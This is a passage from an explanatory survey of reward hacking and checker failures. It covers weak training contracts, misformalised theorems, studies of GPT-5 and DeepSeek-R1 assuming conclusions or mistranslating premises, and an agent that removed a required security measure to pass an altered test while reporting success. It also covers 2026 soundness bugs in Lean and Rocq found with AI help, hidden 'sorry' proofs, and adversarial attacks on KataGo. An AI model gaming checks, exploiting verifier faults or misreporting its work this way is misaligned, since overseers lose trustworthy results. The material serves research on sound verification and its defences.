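Nobody knows how much of the 58.1% came from loopholes, since Tan examined only five test tasks at each checkpoint. Tan then had another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, score a larger collection of 2,334 tasks for how faithful their contracts were, how much of the answer they gave away and how hard they were. About half (1,149) passed. When a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on the filtered tasks, its reward peaked at 24.7% and ended at 9.7%. The filter had also removed the easiest tasks, so the lower score isn't due only to closing loopholes.

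A second system solved 31.1% of the filtered tasks after training, up from 5.4% before. Tan's summary presents the result as a rise from 9.7%, but this system used a 30-billion-parameter model that could read the verifier's error messages and try each task up to four times. The extra attempts contributed little directly, since 87 of the 90 successes in the test logs came on the first attempt.

Better contracts also made learning harder. The training method compares several answers to the same task, and it learns nothing when they all receive the same reward. If each of eight answers succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of getting a useful mixture is

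1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

This is 99% when p is 0.5, but only 15% when p is 0.02. Removing easy loopholes makes the reward more faithful to the designer's goal, but it also lowers p, so the model learns from the reward less often.

### When the formal statement is wrong

A *misformalisation* is a formal statement that doesn't capture the intended one. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of open mathematical problems written for the proof assistant Lean, distinguishes three sources of such errors. The translator may mistranslate a clear statement, the original may leave out details that the translator has to supply, or the author may have misstated the original.

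*h1* (2026), which describes a theorem-proving system, gives the example of a formal version of the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions. The formal definition left out the Hausdorff condition, which requires that any two distinct points have neighbourhoods that don't overlap. The statement therefore also covered spaces that the conjecture excludes, and one of them served as a counterexample. The refutation was valid for the formal statement but didn't bear on the intended conjecture.

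A model can also exploit the checker when a problem asks for an answer as well as a proof. Suppose the task is to find the largest possible number of objects of some kind and prove that it is the largest. If the model may define the answer itself, it can define it as "the largest possible number", which makes the proof trivial. *h1* doesn't count such submissions as solutions and fixes the answer in advance where it can.

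Defects of this sort are common in the benchmarks researchers use to test provers. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found 16 problems in one well-known benchmark that nobody could prove as written, and noted that a model gets full credit for proving an oversimplified version of a problem. Gupta and Joshi report that *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) recorded 4,833 findings across five benchmarks and proved 398 of them mechanically.

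A model that writes both the formal statement and its proof could in principle choose a statement that is easy to prove. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) looked for this in GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, using 303 logic problems in English. The models had to turn the premises into axioms and the conclusion into a theorem, then either prove or disprove the theorem in Lean or answer that neither was possible.

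The researchers found no systematic gaming when a model did everything in one pass, and between 94% and 98% of the definite answers were correct. In further runs, they told the models which answer to prove, once in each direction for every problem. Faithful axioms should normally allow at most one of the two proofs, and the models mostly reported failure when told to prove the wrong answer. A hint that a literal translation might not be enough made unfaithful translations more common among the errors, but this involved only 17 cases.

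Kim and colleagues then split the work into two stages. In the first, the model wrote the axioms and the theorem. In the second, it received them with an instruction not to change them, and wrote the proof. Accuracy fell, and the two models were unfaithful at different stages. GPT-5 added new axioms during the second stage in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases that the researchers classified, it had assumed the conclusion. DeepSeek-R1 almost never altered the axioms in the second stage, but it sometimes mistranslated the premises in the first.

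One problem shows both patterns. The premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The proof also needs the fact that Tokyo hosted those games, which the premise doesn't state. GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, couldn't complete the proof, and added the conclusion as an axiom, but then answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a statement about the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. Its written reasoning included the remark that this reading "would make the theorem trivial".

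Ordinary software can catch GPT-5's change by comparing the axioms before and after the second stage, but it can't catch DeepSeek-R1's, because the formal text is consistent throughout and just doesn't match the English. A language model that Kim and colleagues used as a judge also missed this case, as well as one in which "a design by Max" became a design that Max adores. The finding of no systematic gaming therefore covers only the kinds of gaming that the researchers could detect.

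These results are compatible with Tan's, because Kim and colleagues tested finished models that had an honest alternative to gaming the checker, whereas Tan trained a model for hundreds of steps on a reward that weak contracts made easy to earn. *SpecRL* (2026), which trains models to write specifications for existing programs, guards against the same pressure by giving no reward for empty statements such as "ensures true". Otherwise, an empty statement that passes could score higher than a meaningful one that fails.

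Long projects can also drift from the designer's intent without any such reward. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes agents that wrote definitions so loose that later results became trivial to prove. Agents that inherited a false statement tended to work around it, and other agents built on the workaround until people had to undo the whole chain.

### Why some leaks do little damage

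Skalse and colleagues proved that raising an imperfect score can lower the true reward, but their theorem doesn't establish how often this happens in real training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured the damage from a commonly used checker by training a small coding model on 250 programming tasks. Five training runs used the tasks' original tests as the reward, about three per task, and five used a separate set of about 105 tests per task.

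The original tests accepted many programs that the larger set rejected, and so gave 8.37 percentage points more reward. But on new tasks, the models trained on the larger set did only 0.20 points better, and Zhang's analysis put the likely upper limit of that advantage at 0.75 points. Programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set didn't become more common during training. The untrained model was already writing the same wrong programs, and the weak tests didn't discourage them.

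The reward figures also overstate the problem. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the larger tests and judged only about 48% to be wrong. In most of the other cases, the larger tests were flawed, for instance because they rejected correct code.

Helff and colleagues saw the use of a loophole grow during training, but Zhang didn't. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong the Same Way*. They tested it on a tiny network that learned to multiply single digits. For each of 64 problems, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

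Because a network uses the same weights for every problem, rewarding "17" as the answer to 6 × 7 also makes "17" more likely as the answer to 3 × 8. If the checker rejects "17" for 3 × 8, training on that problem pushes its probability back down. The share of rewarded answers that were wrong fell from about 13% to 2.5% when the checker accepted a different wrong answer for each problem. When it accepted the same wrong answer for all 64 problems, the share ended at 16% on average, ranging from 2% to 56% across runs. With training steps three times as large, the share rose by 60 percentage points.

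This explanation fits the two larger studies. Listing the examples works on every train puzzle, but a wrong program that passes one coding task's tests is usually useless for another task. Li and colleagues present the explanation as a hypothesis, and they base it on a network with about 100,000 parameters.

The effect of training also depends on how often the model already produces wrong answers that the checker accepts. In simulations with a neural policy, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) found that when half of the accepted answers were wrong at the start of training, acceptance rose but correctness fell. When a tenth were wrong, both rose.

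Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from 58 studies that the pattern of a checker's errors matters more than their number. In one study they cite, reversing the reward on 40% of questions lowered a model's final score on a mathematics test only from 75.85% to 72.02%. In another, by Egashira and colleagues, a checker that wrongly rewarded a single word cut correct answers from 85.6% to 0.6%. A model can learn to exploit an error that it can trigger reliably, while random errors largely cancel out.

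### Measured effects of repairs

Strengthening the specification had the clearest effect in the train puzzles, where one extra test kept the gap near zero. In Zhang's experiment, it removed 8.37 points of undeserved reward but barely changed ability. Which errors a repair removes can matter more than how many. On multiplication problems, Li and colleagues found that two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart. They advise first fixing the mistakes that a model repeats across many problems.

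Repairs can also introduce new errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which language models wrote extra tests to close gaps in coding tasks. Nearly 62% of those tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

Before training starts, designers can look for tasks whose tests accept incorrect programs. For each task, Zhang drew 16 programs from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed a larger set. The ranking of tasks by this count correlated strongly (0.80) with how much undeserved reward they later gave. On the tasks this audit flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the larger tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. The method takes little compute, but it needs a second, stricter checker.

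Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, tested checkers by feeding them wrong answers designed to expose common programming mistakes. A mathematics checker that accepted the first number it found passed 83% of the wrong answers. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut this to 23%, and reading numbers more strictly cut it to zero. Ray had planted the bugs, so the zero shows only that the fixes worked on known faults. One existing mathematics checker accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. A stricter one accepted none but could read only 76% of the replies, compared with 90% for the first. Neither rejected any of the 40 correct answers.

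Another approach is to prove that a task is defective before an agent starts work. SpecGuard, a system by Biyani and Dvijotham, looks for contradictions between a coding task's description and its tests. In one of their examples, somebody had altered a test so that it conflicted with the task. An agent made the test pass by removing a security measure that the task required it to keep, and reported success.

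On tasks with deliberately altered tests, SpecGuard running on GPT-5.6 Sol found a conflict in 57.0% of cases, 51.1% by proof and the rest by running code. It wrongly cleared 8.1% and reached no verdict on the remaining 34.9%. The same model acting as an ordinary judge wrongly cleared 39.8%. SpecGuard raised false alarms on 6.0% of sound tasks, compared with 2.3% for the judge. A designer could hold back every task that SpecGuard did not clear, which would stop about 92% of the defective tasks but also about 24% of the sound ones. Of 22 real conflicts from public software projects, SpecGuard identified nine and reached no verdict on twelve.

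Checking whether a specification conflicts with the task can't detect a specification that is too weak. The cowbell contract requires an answer that is never negative, which is also true of the right answer, so the contract doesn't contradict the task and SpecGuard would not have rejected it.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, audited each program that a model submitted. Software compared the submitted contract with the original and looked for statements that told the verifier to assume what the program was supposed to prove. The reward put honest failure above dishonest success:

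| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Verified, with the contract unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Changed the contract | −1 to 0 |
| Assumed what it should have proved | −2 or less |

Partial proofs earned credit for each obligation they met, and the software fixed the list of obligations in advance so that a model couldn't shorten it. Partial credit also eased the shortage of training signal that Tan ran into, because two failed attempts could now receive different scores. On a set of Dafny programming tasks, a model with 35 billion parameters improved from 66.1% to 93.5% with partial credit, and to 71.0% with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for anything else. Both versions required a sound proof, so the difference measures the effect of partial credit. Ma and colleagues didn't test the effect of the audit separately.

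The audit guarantees that the contract is the one the designer supplied, but the contract may be weak or may describe something other than the software people will run. In another experiment, the model had to fix a bug in a real software project and also write and verify a small program that captured the required behaviour. After training, up to 89.9% of attempts included a fully verified program, but at most 72.5% of the fixes passed the project's own tests, which the model never saw.

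## Recorded failures of proof checkers under pressure from capable models

Most of the models in those experiments exploited weak specifications, but a capable model could also look for faults in the checker itself. Proof assistants are the strictest checkers in wide use, and in 2026 people working with AI found serious faults in two of the best known, Rocq and Lean.

Users of a proof assistant don't have to trust most of its parts. Lean users can add their own notation and write metaprograms, which are programs that build proofs or change how Lean reads a file. These programs must still pass a fully spelled-out proof to the kernel, a much smaller program that checks every step against the rules of the logic. A bug in the kernel can let an invalid proof through, while bugs elsewhere usually make valid proofs fail.

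The worst kernel bugs allow a proof of False, a statement that should have no proof, because every other statement follows from False. Suppose a kernel accepted a proof that 0 = 1. Multiplying both sides by any number n gives 0 = n, so all numbers are equal. A designer could then "prove" that a robot always stays 100 metres from the nearest person, whatever the robot did. A model rewarded for verified programs could collect the reward for any program by attaching the same false proof.

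People have also found such faults in Isabelle and many other proof assistants besides Lean, according to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post about one of the 2026 cases. In 2026, the public issue tracker for Agda, another proof assistant, listed nine open and 74 closed reports of proofs of False.

### March to September 2026

In March, people asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to break the Rocq proof checker, and with tips from experts it found seven proofs of False. This is different from a model breaking a checker on its own to earn a reward.

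On 22 July 2026 the Lean developers fixed a kernel fault that Patrick Hulin had found with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The fix added a missing check of one kind of definition for leftover variables, which have no meaning outside the place that introduced them. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*, only a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the fault, and such a program already had more direct ways to make Lean accept a bad proof.

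In the next, more serious case, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture on 25 July. The conjecture, which is nearly a century old, is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, and tripled and increased by one when odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Lean's kernel accepted the "disproof", and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust.

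The proof exploited two unrelated faults, which the Lean developers explain in an account quoted by forum user skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. When Lean's kernel processed certain data types built from other data types, it dropped parameters that the definition never used, and so never checked their contents. Nanoda did check those contents, but it failed to verify a name in another kind of expression. Kumar's proof put an expression that the old version of nanoda would accept into a parameter that Lean's kernel dropped.

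On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. An hour later the developers posted a fix that made the kernel check the dropped parameters. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda fault, which was fixed about a week before the Lean report. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the Lean fix, suggested another explanation, that models had recently become strong enough to find such bugs.

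Kumar meant the disproof as a demonstration. He is a co-author of Candle, a checker with a mathematical proof of its own correctness, and he used the episode when he launched a company that relies on Candle. The case shows that an expert with AI help could defeat two kernels at once, but it isn't an example of a model deciding to cheat.

More faults followed in August. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* lists 12 changes to the kernel, five of which fixed definite soundness bugs, including the two from July. Eleven days later, *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)*, also in the Lean Language Reference, described several others:

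- The kernel combined stored results of earlier comparisons, so its answer could depend on the order of the comparisons. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported this using the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent then built two different exploits. The repair stores each result separately.
- The kernel sometimes misjudged whether an expression was a proposition and skipped a safeguard as a result. A stricter test fixed this.
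- On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, a counter could overflow and corrupt the kernel's data. The repair prevents the corruption.

The developers also added checks to catch some malformed definitions that an earlier check might miss. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* credits AI adversarial testing with finding three soundness issues. People were again deliberately looking for faults, and the developers could fix the ones they reported.

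The last fault was outside the kernel. Lean can work out the value of an expression from its logical definition or, much faster, by compiling and running it. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, reports that for certain inputs to a function for cutting pieces out of text, the definition gave an empty string and the compiled code gave the whole original string. Lean could therefore prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and from that contradiction prove Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The editor displayed the blue check marks that normally indicate a finished proof.

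Trail of Bits found the disagreement while using GPT-5.6 to test a new code-review skill. The Lean developers merged a fix for a related memory problem about three hours after the report, and removed the disagreement itself within five days. A careful user could have spotted the trick without either fix, because Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem. The list for this theorem included an extra axiom that let Lean accept the compiled result on trust.

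### Accepted proofs with a hidden gap

The recorded case closest to unprompted cheating involves a weaker model and an older fault. A Lean user can write "sorry" in place of a missing step, and Lean then treats the step as an axiom. In Lean 4.9.0, a command that searches for a proof could leave such a gap without the usual warning. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a language model trained to write Lean proofs, exploited this fault, its developers reported in 2025.

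Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, listed the axioms behind each of the model's accepted proofs on PutnamBench, a set of competition problems. Some proofs had compiled and passed the standard scan for "sorry" but still depended on the placeholder axiom.

| Attempts per problem | Invalid proofs, ordinary sampling | Invalid proofs, tree search |
|---|---|---|
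| 32 | 4 | 11 |
| 128 | 8 | 19 |

The tree search's reward depended partly on how many attempts compiled, so a proof with a hidden gap could earn the same reward as a real one. Vamshi and Yang call this reward hacking, but they don't attribute the higher counts to the search method. The kernel worked correctly, since the proofs were valid if the placeholder was accepted as an axiom. The mistake was to count a proof as complete without listing its axioms. Listing them would also expose the cases in Kim and colleagues' experiments where GPT-5 added the conclusion as an axiom.

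### A bet on 48 hours of scrutiny

In September 2026 two specialists bet $256, payable to charity, on whether a flawed AI-written proof would get past experts. For the "yes" side to win, someone must post an AI-generated Lean proof of an apparently significant result within a year. The proof must pass comparator, Lean's recommended tool for checking suspect proofs, and at least two experienced Lean programmers must spend time discussing it. It must then take at least 48 hours for anyone to discover the flaw, which can be a subtly wrong statement or a fault in Lean.

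A formal-methods researcher with about eight years' experience argues the "yes" side. The researcher says that AI companies have strong commercial reasons to train models on tasks with automatic checks, and that reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's models found all the faults in Lean because somebody asked them to, or found some while gaming a reward. Security failures can also come from things the designers never considered. The Rowhammer attack, for example, exploits the physics of memory chips, while proofs about software normally assume that memory works correctly.

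A programmer who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms argues the "no" side. The programmer also expects more kernel faults and more cheating, but disagrees with the other side about detection, arguing that exploits are brittle and tend to look wrong under at least one kind of inspection. For instance, writing out the faulty Collatz definition as ordinary Lean code produces an error before the definition reaches the kernel. Metaprograms that interfere with checking have to use a few distinctive commands, which reviewers can search for. Comparator also leaves a file of plain data that experts can examine without running any of the attacker's code.

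The programmer concedes that a small exploit inside a very large proof would be much harder to find, and some of the most important AI proofs are now enormous. Hindustan Times reports in *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November, in a proof of about 17 million lines of Lean. Automated searches can still cover every line, so the argument for "no" still holds, but only if somebody has thought of the right search.

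The Collatz case doesn't settle the matter. Three days passed between the disproof and the formal report, but people who reviewed the proof could tell that it was cheating. The bet may not settle it either. It would resolve to "no" if a flaw existed but nobody found it within the year, and it could resolve to "yes" because of a badly written statement even if Lean's kernel had no faults.

### What each defence stops

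The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* advises different checks for honest and malicious proofs, and puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. For high-risk cases it recommends comparator, which works as follows, according to Reservoir's *Comparator*:

1. A person writes the theorem's statement in a trusted file and leaves the proof blank.
2. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, which restricts what the submitted code can do to the computer.
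3. It exports the result as plain data.
4. It confirms that the statement and the definitions it uses match the trusted file, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
5. Lean's kernel checks the exported proof again. If the user turns on a further option, nanoda checks it too.

The Lean faults described above got past different checks, some of them much simpler than comparator.

| Fault | What it got past | What stops it |
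|---|---|---|
| Leftover variables | Lean's kernel, in an ordinary build | Comparator |
| Unused parameters (Collatz) | Comparator with Lean's kernel; old nanoda | Current nanoda |
| Misjudged propositions | Lean's kernel and nanoda | Probably lean4lean, a third kernel |
| Combined comparisons | Lean's kernel | Nanoda |
| Overflowing counter | Lean's kernel | Nanoda |
| Compiled code that disagrees with its definition | The editor's check marks | The list of axioms |
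| Hidden "sorry" | Compilation and a standard scan | The list of axioms |

A second, independent kernel protects better against accidental errors than against an attacker. The usual case for independent kernels, made in Hindustan Times, is that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. If two kernels each wrongly accepted one bad proof in 1,000, and their errors were unrelated, both would accept only one in a million. But an attacker chooses which proof to submit, and Kumar's contained a separate trick for each kernel. A second kernel gives the attacker another fault to find, which is much weaker protection than the multiplication suggests. Kernels can also have the same fault. Nanoda accepted the bogus proof that relied on misjudged propositions, and lean4lean had the Collatz fault because its developers had ported that part from Lean's own kernel.

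Even so, extra kernels are easy to find and usually take little time to run. In late November 2026 the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test of proof checkers, listed 36 of them, including one in COBOL and one in the typesetting language TeX, though some are variants of the same program. Lean's official checker needed about 34 minutes of processor time for the main mathematical library, compared with 16 minutes for nanoda and about one minute for the fastest checker. Nine of the 36 accepted at least one of the 97 invalid proofs in the test set. Fifteen rejected all 97, which shows only that they handle the tricks people have already collected.

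A verified kernel has a proof that its code follows the rules of the logic, so it should also resist tricks that nobody has collected. Lean4lean's developers are working towards this and have proved parts of their kernel correct, which uncovered one soundness bug. They haven't finished the part that handles nested data types, where the Collatz fault was. Their kernel also wrongly rejects a few valid proofs, including a large one about the Navier–Stokes equations that 27 of the arena's checkers accept. Rejecting a valid proof is safer than accepting an invalid one, but it makes the kernel hard to use as the only checker.

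Isolation takes time and depends on the sandbox, and comparator's instructions include an extra command to guard against a known weakness in the one it uses. Axiom Math's *verify_proof*, a service for checking large numbers of proofs, relies on the Lean environment behaving correctly, and Axiom Math warns that "a sufficiently creative adversary" can exploit this. A company training a model may have to check millions of proofs, so it has good reason to choose the faster check, even though training would reward a successful exploit and make it more common. The company could compromise by using the fast check first and sending only the proofs it accepts through comparator and a second kernel.

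None of these tools can check whether the trusted statement is the right one. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, told Superinteressante (*Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*) that the proof had passed when members of the Lean community checked it with kernels they had built themselves. Mathematicians were still debating whether the proof answered the original question.

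Reading the statement is much less work than reading the proof. Nobody can read a proof of 17 million lines, but the Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines to state using standard definitions that many mathematicians know well. But the specification for a warehouse robot or an airline's booking agent would rest on definitions that its designers made up, so few people outside the project could notice a mistake.

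## AlphaZero: search guided by a learned evaluator

Millions of people know the definition of checkmate, so someone would soon notice if a designer wrote it down wrongly. This makes chess a good test of what a correct written goal can do in a system that learns almost everything else. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, started with only the rules and random play. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) report in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that, after training, it won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, drew 72 and lost none. In Kautz's scheme, AlphaZero is, like AlphaGo, a program that calls a network.

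### How the program chooses and learns

1. The network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and a value v between −1 and 1, which estimates the final result for the player whose turn it is.
2. The search runs many simulations, 800 per move during training. Each one starts from the current position and works down a tree of possible continuations, always taking the move with the highest selection score (given below).
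3. A simulation stops when it reaches a position that is new to the tree. If the game is over there, the rules score it as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. Otherwise the network's value serves as the score. The search adds this result to the average for every move along the path, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves.
4. After the last simulation, the program plays the move it tried most often. During training it picks moves in proportion to how often it tried them, which adds variety.
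5. At the end of the game the rules give the result, z, and training adjusts the network.

Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, write out the selection score for a move a:

score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √(ΣN) / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average result of move a so far, P(a) is the network's probability for it, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and ΣN is the total number of tries for all moves from that position. The first term favours moves that have gone well. The second favours moves that have a high probability but few tries, and the constant c sets the weight of this second term.

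Training reduces the following loss:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

The first term penalises the network for predicting the wrong result. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities, p, match π, the share of the search's tries that went to each move. The third keeps the weights, θ, small.

Of the two training targets, only the game's outcome, z, comes directly from the rules. The search produces the other, the move probabilities π, mostly from the network's estimates. The rules also determine which moves are legal and score any finished game that a simulation reaches. When a simulation stops before the end of a game, the search relies on the network's evaluation, so the program works towards positions that the network values highly, whether or not they lead to a win. Even z departs slightly from real chess, because Silver and colleagues stopped games that exceeded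 a maximum length and counted them as draws.

### One wrong value in a small tree

Suppose the program must choose between moves A and B, the network gives each a probability of 0.5, and c is 1. The network values the position after A at 0.6, which is too high because one of the opponent's two replies wins the game at once. The network gives that reply a probability of 0.1. The other reply is harmless, and the position after it really is worth 0.6 to the program. Every position after B is worth 0.2, and the network values those positions correctly. The search breaks ties in favor of A and the harmless reply.

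| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Move tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A | 0.6, from the network |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.50 | A, harmless reply | 0.6, from the network |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.71 | A, winning reply | −1, from the rules |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.87 | B | 0.2, from the network |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.70 | B | 0.2, from the network |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.57 | B | 0.2, from the network |
| 7 | 0.37 | 0.51 | B | 0.2, from the network |

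The third simulation finds the loss, and A's average falls from 0.6 to 0.07. A program that stopped after five simulations would still play A, because it had tried A three times and B only twice, but one that stopped after seven would play B.

More search corrects the mistake here because the game can end just one reply later. More search would also help if it reached later positions that the network valued correctly. But if the network misjudges every position within reach, extra simulations only average the same mistake. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging helps AlphaZero because errors in a large tree tend to cancel out, whereas traditional chess programs pass the largest error up to the root of the tree. But errors can cancel only if the network overvalues some positions and undervalues others.

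### Changing the rules

Changing the rules tests whether they control the system. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) tried nine changes to chess and trained a new AlphaZero from scratch for each. Eight changed the legal moves, for example by banning castling or letting pawns move sideways. The ninth changed the goal, so that a player who forced stalemate won instead of drawing.

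The edits affected play. Where a variant added new kinds of move, AlphaZero used them in a large share of games, often several times in one game. There is less evidence about the changed goal, which made stalemate a win. Some endgames that would have been drawn became wins, but White's average score in games at a minute per move was 51.1%, compared with 50.8% in ordinary chess. That figure measures how fair the variant is to the two sides, so it is weak evidence of how well AlphaZero pursued stalemate. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, helped to assess the quality of play because the new games had no established opponents.

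Tomašev and colleagues trained a new network for every variant, so their results don't show how a network trained on the old rules would play under new ones. The algorithm's design suggests that a ban on castling would take effect on the next move, because software removes illegal moves before the program chooses. A new score for stalemate would take effect only where the search reached a stalemate. Suppose stalemate now scores 1, move A forces it in 30 moves, and move B gives a small advantage worth 0.2. The old network would value the positions after A at about 0, because they led to a draw under the old rules. Unless some simulations reached the stalemate, the program would play B.

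If designers edited a constraint, the change would therefore take effect immediately, but a change to the goal would take full effect only after retraining. Unlike the warehouse planner, AlphaZero has to choose a move before its search reaches the written goal, so estimates learned under the old goal can change its choice.

Retraining at least now takes much less computing power. AlphaZero learned chess in nine hours, using 5,000 specialised processors to generate games. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a similar program in two and a half days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The program reached a rating of about 3,250 on a scale set by Stockfish, well beyond any human.

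### Wins that take too long

AlphaZero's written goal is to win, regardless of how many moves it takes. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) studied the consequences in Hex, a game in which each player tries to build a chain of pieces across the board. The AlphaZero agent in the study played very well on a 9-by-9 board but sometimes delayed a win it could have had immediately. From one winning position, it took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. The tests also looked for moves that couldn't affect the result, and by the end of training the agent played such moves in 25% of them.

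The network gave almost every move in these positions a value close to 1, so the search had little basis for choosing the quickest win. Lovering and colleagues point out that the loss contains no term for winning sooner, and that slower moves aren't necessarily mistakes, since the agent can still win. The agent followed its designers' specification, but like the STRIPS goal that left out where object C should end up, that specification omitted something people might take for granted.

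A designer can add the missing preference by discounting later results. Braun's program discounts them by 1% for each move by either player. But as with the coffee robot, a discount can make a quick gamble worth more than a slow but certain win. Braun says it is unresolved whether the discount helps.

### Mistakes that search hides

Strong play can conceal large errors in the network. Grupen and colleagues trained AlphaZero on noughts and crosses, a game small enough that they could check the network's value for every legal position. The program played perfectly, yet the network sometimes confidently predicted a loss in winning positions. The errors were largest in positions that had rarely or never come up in training.

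The two outputs could also contradict each other. In one position, the network gave a high probability to a winning move and a value that predicted a loss. The loss function allows this because it scores the two outputs separately. To find more errors, Grupen and colleagues made trained programs play the moves they rated worst, which led to unfamiliar positions. In 100,000 such games of Connect Four, they found more than 50,000 endgame positions with badly wrong values. They then changed the training so that the program sometimes chose moves using only its value estimates. This change, together with extra training on rotated and reflected boards, reduced the mismatch in these unfamiliar positions by 57% in Connect Four and 76% in a larger version of noughts and crosses.

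These were small networks in solved games, but in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found a similar mismatch in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method. They read out the move that Leela's network would choose at each stage of its internal processing, and collected 8,648 chess puzzles in which an intermediate stage found the right move but the final output was a different one. In 97.0% of these, the network's value output gave a better chance of winning after the right move than after its final choice.

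The network typically played a quiet, safe move instead of a sacrifice or a check. When the researchers altered its internal activity to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues also ran Leela's training search on each puzzle, and it tried the right move most often in 99.4% of them. Training on these positions would therefore have taught the network the right answer, so the written goal wasn't at fault. They think such positions probably never came up in training, where cautious moves usually worked. With enough search, the full program found the right moves, but the network's bias toward safe moves slowed it down.

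### Weak players that beat superhuman Go programs

An opponent can also steer a game towards positions that the network misjudges. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, the strongest public Go program at the time. KataGo learns by playing itself, much as AlphaZero does.

Their first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game. Under the computer scoring rules KataGo used, a few stray enemy stones could stop a large area from counting as its territory. The researchers then gave KataGo a hand-written rule against passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games it then played.

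A second adversary, trained against the repaired program, found a different weakness. It let KataGo build a large ring of connected stones and then captured the ring. KataGo usually put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often recognised the danger only one move before the capture. The adversary wasn't a good Go player, and human amateurs could beat it. More search helped KataGo, but not enough:

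| KataGo's simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two figures come from 50 games each. With 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Running 10 million can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

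The rules scored all of these games correctly, and winning was still KataGo's written goal. But training had applied that goal only to positions that came up when KataGo played itself. In the ring positions, the search was maximising an estimate that no longer tracked winning. As in the coin game, correct scoring didn't help in situations that training had left out.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. For the first, KataGo's developer had added hand-made ring positions to its training. The retrained networks resisted the original adversary, but a newly trained adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations per move. Another adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 simulations per move, by using an unrelated trick to make it give away two stones.

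The second defence alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The final KataGo network could beat all the attackers from earlier rounds, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train that network, beat it in 81% of games at 512 simulations. For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently, but ring attacks beat that too. They suspect the problem comes from training a program only against itself.

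The defences made attacks harder, and Wang and colleagues thought much more training of this kind could plausibly make KataGo impractical to exploit. The results are for networks from 2024 and earlier, so they don't establish whether today's Go programs have the same weakness.

### Strong chess without a search

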